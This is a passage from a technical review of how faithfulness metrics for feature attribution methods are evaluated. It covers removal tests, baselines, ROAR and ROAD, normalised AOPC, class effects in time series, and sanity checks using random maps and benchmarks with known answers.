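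DPC also gives the wrong result for this function. The attribution is −2, the distance is 3 and the prediction change is −3, so the DPC (again using xᵢ − bᵢ) is +3, although a correct local explanation should have a negative DPC. The gradient correctly indicates that a small decrease in x would raise the score, but removal lowers x by 3, which is far more than a small decrease. Iselborn and colleagues say that DPC measures the same property as infidelity for small noise, but this holds only if the model behaves similarly near the input and on the way to the baseline.

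### Images

Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that DPC is less accurate for data with many features, such as images. Even when DPC raised the scores of versions without the multiplication, some could still rank below the versions with it. They suspect one cause is that the altered images are unlike the training data, which may affect highly nonlinear models most.

The other suspected cause is that each step removes many pixels but uses only one sign for all the attributions and one for all the perturbations. For example, suppose two pixels have slopes of 1 and 3 and lie 3 above and 2 below the baseline, respectively. Removing both changes the score by −3 + 6 = +3, as the gradient predicts. The attributions add up to 4 and the signed distances to 1, so both signs are positive and the DPC is +3. The test therefore counts a correct prediction as an error, which the signs were meant to prevent.

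Iselborn and colleagues think these problems reduce the metric's effectiveness only slightly. They suggest studying the number of steps, adapting the step size, and replacing the baseline with small local changes. Local changes look most promising because they would keep the altered inputs close to the original. If the test also lowered every feature by the same small amount, it would need no correction for sign or size on a linear model.

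## How much of the score comes from the test itself?

Small local changes would also spare the tester from choosing what to put in place of a removed feature, a choice every removal test requires. For a photograph, the options for this replacement, or baseline, include black, the average colour of the dataset, random noise and the image's own pixels in shuffled order. To measure how much the choice matters, Picard and colleagues used over 15 attribution methods to explain the predictions of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on more than 2,000 photographs. They then computed each method's deletion score with 11 baselines. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline, even though the classifier and the heatmaps stayed the same, so a tester could look for a baseline that favours a particular method.

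### Why the baseline changes the ranking

The cause is already present in linear models, where the best ranking of features depends on how the test changes them. Replacing features with zero favours ranking by contribution, while adding noise to their values makes the best order depend only on the weights.

A method can also score better by using the same baseline as the test. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) tried its own attribution method with several baselines. The choice hardly changed how the heatmaps looked, but it changed their deletion and insertion scores significantly. The scores were best when the method used both a black image and a blurred one, the baselines that the test used for deletion and insertion.

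Sometimes the user's question determines the baseline. A loan applicant who asks why her score differs from the average applicant's has already chosen the average. Pixels have no similarly natural baseline. A black or grey patch looks empty to people but may not be neutral for a network. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50 images that contained nothing but the baseline, it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

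Insertion, which starts from the baseline, gave much more stable rankings on ResNet50 (though somewhat less stable ones on a vision transformer, a different type of network). Picard and colleagues don't think this makes it the better test. At each step, they measured the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the area under the insertion curves came from images far from the training data, while most of the area under the deletion curves came from images close to it. They suggest that a method does well on insertion if it quickly brings the image close to the training data, whatever the baseline was. If so, the rankings are stable because they measure this rather than faithfulness.

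The 80% figure describes the total area, not the differences between methods. Every deletion curve starts at the intact image, and a curve that falls quickly has most of its area near the start. But methods can differ only after the removals begin, so the part of the curve that determines the ranking may lie further from the training data than the 80% figure suggests.

### Inputs unlike the training data

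A half-blackened photograph is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the model's training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how badly a network can handle such inputs. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information about the class, but the original network couldn't use it.

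Hooker and colleagues conclude that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether a score fell because the test removed important information or because the input looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that the cause of the drop is clear for a given trained model, because only the replaced features changed, and that a model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model.

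Hase and colleagues also object that a model's response to an unfamiliar input can depend on its random starting weights and training settings, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a developer trains a language model to label single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurs in the training data. The model's score for that token depends largely on the starting weights and settings, and so does every prediction change that a tester computes from it.

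Both arguments apply to networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict. A linear model applies the same formula to every input, yet prediction change still misjudges its gradient. Remedies for unfamiliar inputs therefore can't correct the errors caused by the sign and size of a feature's difference from the baseline.

### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, overwrites the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The tester repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should be low even though the network was trained on altered images.

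The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, all familiar methods, did worse than random rankings and no better than an edge detector. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random. In the prediction-change experiments of Iselborn and colleagues, which used other models and data, Integrated Gradients scored higher than VarGrad.

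ROAR takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 methods and variants on three datasets, Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset, so it can't assess the explanation of a single prediction.

A more basic difficulty is that ROAR measures the accuracy of networks other than the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They support the method with an artificial dataset of 16 features. Four features carry a weak signal about the label, and all 16 share a strong random disturbance. They tested the ranking they consider worst, which puts the 12 features without a signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so this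 ranking looked good, but with retraining accuracy held up until those 12 features, 75% of the total, were gone.

The example supports ROAR less than it seems to. Hooker and colleagues used a least-squares model, which gives weight to the 12 features because they help it subtract the shared disturbance from the other four. The original model depends on the 12 features and loses accuracy without them, but a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly shows that the data contain the signal elsewhere, but it does not show the original model's dependence on the 12 features.

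Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove a more general version of this point. Their example has two coin flips as features, and the first flip is also the label. Once the first flip is removed, no retrained model can recover the label. An attribution that always ranks that flip highest therefore gets the best possible ROAR score, even if it doesn't depend on the model at all.

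The shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model, but scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that show roughly what is missing.

This suggests an easy way to improve a score, which is to blur the attribution map. Song and colleagues did this before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the model, since it uses only the map, but it turns scattered pixels into patches. It improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and amounts removed, although some of the differences were small. A second filter, which spreads each local maximum over its surroundings, helped in 74. The same bias may explain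 part of the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

### Filling the gaps less visibly

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another way the shape of the gaps distorts ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test leaves a gap on that side. A retrained network can then predict the side from the position of the gap, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good attribution gets a bad score.

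Rong and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the test removed, and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the tester wants to know, is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add once x′ is known. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, one can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

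To see how large this effect is, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input. A network that saw the full images reached 85%. With a fixed filler colour, this version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four methods when the test removed the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and best when it removed the least relevant first (LeRF). The leak would explain both results, because it keeps accuracy high in either order, which counts against a method in MoRF and in its favour in LeRF.

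Their remedy, called ROAD for "remove and debias", makes the gaps hard to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't identify the filled pixels by their smoothness.

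Rong and colleagues compared rankings of eight methods using Spearman's rank correlation:

| Rankings compared | Fixed filler colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the better filling, retraining hardly changes the ranking, so the tester can leave it out. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

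Agreement between the two removal orders is welcome, but it doesn't prove that either ranking is right, since two tests with the same bias would also agree. ROAD still favours patches over scattered pixels, because an average of the neighbours restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly but can't restore a whole object. Blurring the attribution map improved ROAD results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

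A generative model could fill the gaps even more convincingly, but Picard and colleagues warn against it. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct attribution highlights the snow. The test removes that snow, but the generative model paints new snow in its place, so the classifier's score for "husky" stays high and the correct attribution appears to have failed. They also show two very different sets of removed pixels that led to nearly the same reconstructed picture and the same deletion score.

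None of the standard baselines the researchers tried removed the evidence for the class while keeping the image close to the training data. Baselines that removed more of the evidence moved the image further from the training data. The researchers therefore propose a separate baseline for each network, an image optimised until the network's second-to-last layer outputs only zeros. This gave a better compromise than the standard baselines. However, an image that is neutral as a whole may not be neutral when the test pastes part of it into a photograph. And if every network has its own baseline, scores for two networks come from two different tests.

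Other researchers have tried to make the result less sensitive to the baseline instead of looking for the right one. Picard and colleagues report that in 2024 Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which amounts to the ABPC. This made their rankings more stable. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and ten baselines and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. They think the earlier study missed this because its baselines removed little information.

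Even for a linear model, subtraction doesn't remove the score's dependence on the baseline. In the three-feature example, changing the baseline from zero to (5, 0, −3) moves the order x₁, x₂, x₃ from the highest possible ABPC, 5, to the lowest, −6. The same change also moved this order from the highest possible AOPC to the lowest.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues change the model instead of the test. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label but with a random 50% to 95% of the words removed. The model is then trained on inputs with missing words, so the tester can evaluate single explanations of that model without retraining it.

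The new training lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six text datasets, and it improved performance on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. A standard model could lose over 10 points more accuracy with one word-removal technique than with another, but the new training almost eliminated these differences.

The explanations' scores changed considerably, and by different amounts for different methods. Hase and colleagues measured sufficiency, for which lower is better, on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. With the standard models, Integrated Gradients scored 43.8 and Anchors, a method that searches for a set of words that fixes the prediction, scored 11.9. With the retrained models, they scored 32.9 and 31.0, so Anchors' lead shrank from 31.9 points to 1.9.

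Hase and colleagues don't claim that this training removes every influence of the random starting weights. The training also doesn't help explain a model that is already in use. As with ROAR, the scores would describe a different model, unless the developer deploys the newly trained one.

### Comparing scores between models

Researchers sometimes use removal scores to argue that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC between models. Such comparisons are unreliable even when the baseline and procedure are the same, because the range of possible scores differs from model to model.

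Besides the two linear models described earlier, Edin and colleagues analysed two models with interactions. Each takes four features that are 0 or 1, and each outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC over all possible removal orders, in the version that leaves out the starting point:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
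| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the "or" model, removing one feature of a pair changes nothing until the other is removed too, whereas in the "and" model removing either one lowers the score. As a result, the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

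Trained language models differ in the same way. On short restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, the highest achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

Normalized AOPC places each score within its range:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A value of 1 means that no order could have scored higher, and 0 means that none could have scored lower. (The equation printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest, which is correct.)

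The two limits are hard to find. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B·N² runs of the model for N words, compared with N for ordinary AOPC. With B = 5, which was enough for most of their datasets, a text of 100 words needs about 50,000 runs, or around a minute on a fast graphics processor. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. One dataset of news articles needed B = 1,000, so a typical article of 37 words takes more than a million runs. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers can reuse them for every method they test on that model.

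Normalising changed the ranking of models considerably. Edin and colleagues measured the agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For comprehensiveness, the correlation was 0.25 on the news articles and between 0.71 and 0.93 on the other long-text datasets. For sufficiency, the lowest correlation was 0.43, on a dataset of film reviews.

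Normalising changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model much less, with correlations of 0.81 or more. It can reorder the methods only when scores are averaged over several inputs, because on any single input it shifts and scales every method's score by the same amounts. Edin and colleagues therefore consider normalising unnecessary for ranking methods on one model, but essential for comparing models, even two that differ only in their random seed.

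Large differences between models remained after normalising. The best attribution method scored 0.75 on one film-review classifier and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second classifier processes text in a way that doesn't fit the assumptions behind current attribution methods, but they haven't tested this.

Normalising doesn't correct the test's treatment of slopes. In the three-feature example with a zero baseline, AOPC can range from 1 to 6, so the gradient's 1.25 normalises to 0.05, while a random order averages 0.5. The limits come from the same overwritten inputs as the score, so a normalised score measures how close a ranking comes to the one that scores highest under this removal procedure.

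### Comparing scores between classes

Test scores can also differ between the classes of a single model. If a network associates the filler value with one class, overwriting features in an input from that class can leave the network's score for that class unchanged or even raise it, however good the attribution is. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, propose that this is why removal tests work well for some classes and hardly at all for others.

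Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods on four datasets of time series, such as sensor readings, with two types of network and a range of filler values. They scored each method by the plain ABPC over the first half of the removals. The removal techniques that gave the highest average scores often produced the largest differences between classes. The gradient frequently scored near or below zero, which they took as a sign that it often ranks features no better than chance. But they had standardised the series and used zero as one of the main fillers. In that setup, even the exact gradient of a linear model scores about the same as random numbers.

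An average over all inputs can hide differences between classes. If the ABPC is 1 for every input in one class and 0 for every input in the other, the average is 0.5, which looks like a decent score. Baer and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty of half the difference between the two class averages, which lowers the score to 0 in this example. With more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs of classes.

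The penalty is based on the assumption that attributions should score equally well in every class, but their quality may differ between classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues investigated this with artificial data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). They hid one pattern, such as a wave or a rising trend, at a random position in 150 time steps of noise. The two classes differed only in the strength or length of the pattern. Because they knew where the pattern was, they could measure how well each attribution located it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

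In most of the eight datasets, the two measures gave higher scores to opposite classes. The attributions located the stronger or longer pattern better in seven datasets, but the removal test scored the weaker or shorter pattern higher in six. For individual inputs, the two measures were only weakly related, with average rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

These figures combine two types of network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and the detailed results show that the networks can behave very differently. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients on the data with a weak or strong trend, when the test replaced removed time steps with zero:

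| Network | Trend | Located the pattern | Removal test (ABPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Weak | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| ResNet | Strong | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| InceptionTime | Weak | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| InceptionTime | Strong | 0.59 | 0.72 |

On InceptionTime, the attributions for weak trends located the trend fairly well but got a removal score of about zero. This is probably because replacing part of a weak trend with zeros weakens it further, which makes the series look even more typical of its class. ResNet has the opposite pattern of removal scores, which would make sense if it associates the zeros with the other class.

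The removal test may be right in some of the table's rows where the measures disagree. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may rely on the moment a pattern begins or ends rather than on its whole length. An attribution that correctly marks only those moments would get a low score for locating the pattern.

A class penalty can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it lowers the result whether the difference comes from the attributions or from the filler. It would be more informative to report the score separately for each class and each network, along with the class the network predicts after every feature is removed.

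## Which metrics recognise an explanation known to be wrong?

A low score on a removal test can come from a bad attribution or from the test itself, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. Researchers have therefore tested the metrics, some by measuring how consistent they are. Others have scored explanations that were clearly bad, such as random numbers, or explanations of models whose workings they knew, and checked whether the scores were what they should be.

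### Do the metrics agree?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their method from psychology, where a test is unreliable if different raters who use it come to different conclusions. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. A common rule of thumb is that values below 0.65 are unreliable.

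The experiment ran a single network, which classified 86% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, on all 10,000 test images. The attribution methods were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive values. An edge detector served as a reference explanation. The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC in the MoRF order after 100 removals, with the dataset's average colour as the filler. Part of this agreement came from the edge detector's consistently low rank. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37, and with random colours as the filler it was 0.13.

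Changing the removal order reversed the ranking of the methods. In the MoRF order, gradient times input or SHAP came first, depending on the filler. In the LeRF order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, while SHAP and gradient times input did worse than random.

Tomsett and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, an edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of even colour, such as sky, and overwriting these removes little information. Second, the network's confidence was above 0.99 for 59% of the images. SHAP and gradient times input can give negative attributions, so the LeRF order starts with evidence against the class. Removing that evidence should raise the score, but a score of 0.99 can barely rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods beat random in the LeRF order too.

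For each method, they also computed the correlation across images between the MoRF and LeRF AOPCs. It ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. The positive sign of these correlations matters more than their variation, which they emphasise. A good explanation has a high AOPC in the MoRF order and a low one in the LeRF order, so the correlation would be negative if both orders picked out the same explanations as good. A positive correlation suggests that the score falls easily for some images, whatever one removes first. This is a good reason to subtract one AOPC from the other, as the ABPC does.

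Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, made a much larger comparison. They applied 17 attribution methods to photographs, 3D medical scans and point clouds, and scored the results with 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability under small changes, and three measure how simple an explanation is. Counting every dataset and network, they examined 7,560 combinations.

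For each method, they tested whether its ranks on metrics of the same kind were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, this was true in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepLiftSHAP and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines from the data. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a method that produces coarse heatmaps), it was true in only about 27% of cases. At the significance level they used, about 10% of cases would pass by chance. The metrics disagreed about as much on every dataset and network, so choosing a different model wouldn't avoid the problem.

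### Why agreement is weak evidence

A metric that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1 without being valid. Tomsett and colleagues say that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of their checks, takes the same position.

A valid metric must rank methods consistently across images only if the same method really is best on every image. If Integrated Gradients describes a network well on one photograph and badly on the next, an accurate metric should rank it differently on the two, and its alpha would be low. An alpha of 0.13 therefore makes an average ranking a poor basis for choosing an explanation for a new image, but the individual scores may still be correct.

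In the study by Klein and colleagues, three simplicity metrics hardly ever disagreed, but all three were probably mistaken. They rated coarse heatmaps as more complex than maps of scattered pixels, even though the coarse heatmaps look less noisy and more focused. Klein and colleagues suspect that the metrics share a flaw, because each treats every pixel separately and ignores whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

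The faithfulness metrics may also share a flaw. At least six of the eleven, including deletion, insertion and ROAD, remove or restore features in the order of the attribution. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods on each, and reporting the average rank and its spread. This protects against one odd metric but not against an assumption that most of them share. Expected Gradients ranked first in their benchmark. It measures contribution relative to typical inputs, so a set of metrics made up mostly of removal tests would rank it above slopes even if slopes described the networks equally well.

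### Telling real explanations from random numbers

A metric should at least give a real explanation a better score than random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured how often this happens. They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

They estimated it by pairing each real explanation u with an explanation v that gave every word a random number between 0 and 1. They assumed that an explanation computed from the model is very likely to be more faithful than random numbers. They prove that if the chance of this assumption being wrong for a pair is below ε, the estimate is off by less than ε.

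The real explanations came from LIME, the removal of single words, the gradient and Integrated Gradients. For the last two, each word's attribution was either the average or the length of a vector, which made six versions in all. Chan and colleagues used three datasets of film reviews and news articles and two classifiers, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN), with 8,000 pairs for each combination. The table shows how often each metric scored the real explanation higher, averaged over the datasets:

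| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with score | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The 8% in the last row is below the 50% a coin flip would get because ties count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so that metric mostly gives both the explanation and the random numbers a zero.

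Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and need few model runs. But on a single text, comprehensiveness scored the random numbers at least as high as the real explanation about one time in four. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because in a short review a random order sometimes puts the right words first.

The table can't show whether the metrics score slopes fairly, because it pools the results for all six versions and only the two gradient versions measure slopes. Suppose comprehensiveness scored those two above random numbers 50% of the time and the other four 90% of the time. The average would be (2 × 50 + 4 × 90)/6 = 76.7%, exactly the figure for BERT. The real breakdown may be more even, but the average doesn't rule out that the metric does no better than chance at distinguishing gradients from random numbers.

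Two metrics that both outperform random numbers can still contradict each other. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked last of four by sufficiency but first by the share of words removed before the predicted class changes.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations that language models write in words. It edits a model so that researchers know which reason the model's answer depends on, which allows a more demanding comparison than a random explanation does. The metrics it tested often failed to beat a random baseline.

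### Random numbers and synthetic data

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) added random attributions to every comparison in XAI-Bench, their benchmark from *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. They generated the data from a known distribution so they could compute correct Shapley values and compare each attribution with those values. The table gives some of their results for a neural network trained on data with nonlinear effects and fairly strongly correlated features. The BreakDown method picks features one at a time by their effect on the score.

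| Metric | Random | SHAP | LIME | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true Shapley values | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| ROAR (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The faithfulness metric in this table is the correlation between each feature's attribution and the change in score when that feature alone is replaced. It clearly separates random numbers from SHAP and LIME. Monotonicity adds features back from the most to the least important and counts how often each one changes the score more than the next. (Chan and colleagues tested a different monotonicity metric, which is a correlation.) The monotonicity values in this table are almost the same for random and real explanations,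 and LIME's is worse than that of random numbers. BreakDown has the best value, although its attributions have the lowest correlation with the true values. Liu and colleagues explain that BreakDown chooses features in much the same way as the metric checks them.

ROAR separates random numbers from the better methods here, but not on a dataset that imitates wine quality records. There, a version of SHAP for correlated features had a correlation of 0.945 with the true Shapley values, the highest of any method, yet its ROAR score was 0.55, worse than the 0.70 for random numbers.

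Infidelity is a different case because Liu and colleagues computed it with Gaussian noise. This makes it a test of slopes, while their known answer consists of contributions. In the experiment with nonlinear effects, MAPLE, which fits local linear models, had the best infidelity, 0.019, but its correlation with the true Shapley values was only 0.53. This doesn't count against infidelity, since one would expect such a result when the metric and the known answer measure different things.

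### Random numbers and photographs

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, tested image metrics with two reference explanations. They reasoned that random numbers should come last and an edge detector second-last, because neither uses the network. They ran the check with 14 real attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network, which covered everyday photographs, pets and chest X-rays:

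| Metric | Random numbers last | Edge detector second-last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (to black) | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Insertion (from black) | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Insertion (from a blurred image) | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Their own metric | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Random numbers had a better average deletion score than eight of the 14 real methods, and all eight produce coarse heatmaps. A likely reason is that black dots scattered over a whole photograph disrupt a network more than a single black patch does. ROAR has the opposite bias and favours patches.

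The metric that passed every check changes each pixel by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, instead of blacking pixels out. Each pixel moves up or down, whichever the gradient indicates will lower the score. The metric then undoes the changes in the order given by the attribution and records how fast the score recovers. This is close to what Iselborn and colleagues suggested for DPC, since the changes are all small and equal in size.

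This metric also tests slopes. In the model s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃, lowering every feature by a small amount ε reduces the score by 7ε. Ranking by the gradient restores x₃ first, then x₁ and x₂, and recovers a total of 4ε, 6ε and then 7ε. Including the starting point, the average recovery is 4.25ε, the highest possible. For the input (3, 5, −1), the contributions are (6, 5, −4). Ranking by contribution restores x₁ first, then x₂ and x₃, and recovers a total of 2ε, 3ε and then 7ε, for an average of 3ε. A random order averages 3.5ε. The metric therefore rates correct contributions below random numbers, just as prediction change does with correct slopes.

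Nieradzik and colleagues report that SmoothGrad came first and the gradient second on all three datasets, and conclude that SmoothGrad is the best available method. A metric that rewards slopes would rank both methods highly regardless of what the networks were doing. Klein and colleagues, whose metrics mostly reward contributions, found that adding SmoothGrad to other methods did not substantially improve faithfulness. The two studies used different networks and data, but the difference between slopes and contributions is enough to explain why different methods came first.

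Nieradzik and colleagues give two more arguments for their metric. Its curves rise at 97% of steps, while deletion and insertion curves move in their expected directions at 65% to 67% of steps. Its rankings of the methods are also the most consistent across datasets and networks. The curves rise steadily because a network behaves almost linearly over one step of brightness, so undoing a harmful change nearly always helps. The advantage in consistency is small, with an average Kendall's correlation of 0.47 against 0.43 for insertion from a blurred image.

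Another kind of bad explanation gives nearly every pixel the same value. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested a map with every pixel set to 0.5 except for one at 0 and one at 1, using 1,000 photographs and four networks. Average Drop, a widely used metric, multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much the network's score falls. Multiplying by 0.5 only darkens the picture, so the network still recognises it and the score barely falls. The flat map did about as well as real methods on Average Drop and on ADCC, a combined metric meant to catch such cases. On ROAD, the flat map, random numbers and a map that was 1 everywhere except for a single pixel all got low scores.

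*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes another map of this kind, Fake-CAM, that outscores leading methods on existing metrics.

### Known answers are slopes, contributions or neither

Detecting attributions that are just random numbers is an easy test for a metric. A stricter test compares the metric's scores with how close each attribution is to a known correct answer. But a feature has both a slope and a contribution, so whoever builds the benchmark has to choose which of them counts as correct, and that choice partly determines which methods can score best.

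Most benchmarks with numerical answers use feature contributions as the correct answer. Koenen and Wright used each feature's term in the formula that generated the data, and found that gradients had almost no correlation with the true effects of continuous features. They argue that gradients are the wrong standard for methods that divide up a model's output. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trained networks on 20 features, of which only five mattered in its linear dataset. For that dataset, the known answer is the absolute value of each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. For the nonlinear datasets, the benchmark estimates the slopes numerically and multiplies them by the input. This makes gradient times input correct by definition, even where the slope at the input is a poor guide to how the output changes between the input and the baseline. The paper's own method is a filtered version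 of gradient times input.

OpenXAI, another benchmark, makes the opposite choice for linear models and treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that this compares the explanation of every input with the same list, although a local explanation should depend on the input. Their criticism is fair if the explanation consists of contributions, which vary with the input. But a linear model's slopes are the same at every input, so a fixed list is correct if the explanation consists of slopes.

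Their second criticism applies to both kinds. OpenXAI compares explanations using measures such as whether the top features match in rank and sign. With two features, these measures score an explanation the same whether the model's coefficients are (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98), even though the second feature is nearly irrelevant in one model and nearly as important as the first feature in the other.

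Other benchmarks record only where the relevant part of the input is. Baer and colleagues did this with patterns in time series, and the software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) now generates such data automatically. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and trained four networks to name the shapes. The backgrounds were the same for all classes, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds, so an explanation that highlights the background is clearly wrong.

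| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Shapley values | Contribution |
| Koenen and Wright | Each feature's term in the formula | Contribution |
| *AGOP-IxG* | Weight or slope times distance from the mean | Contribution |
| OpenXAI, for linear models | The model's coefficients | Slope |
| Baer and colleagues | Position of the pattern | Neither |
| Domeniconi and colleagues | Outline and area of the shape | Neither |

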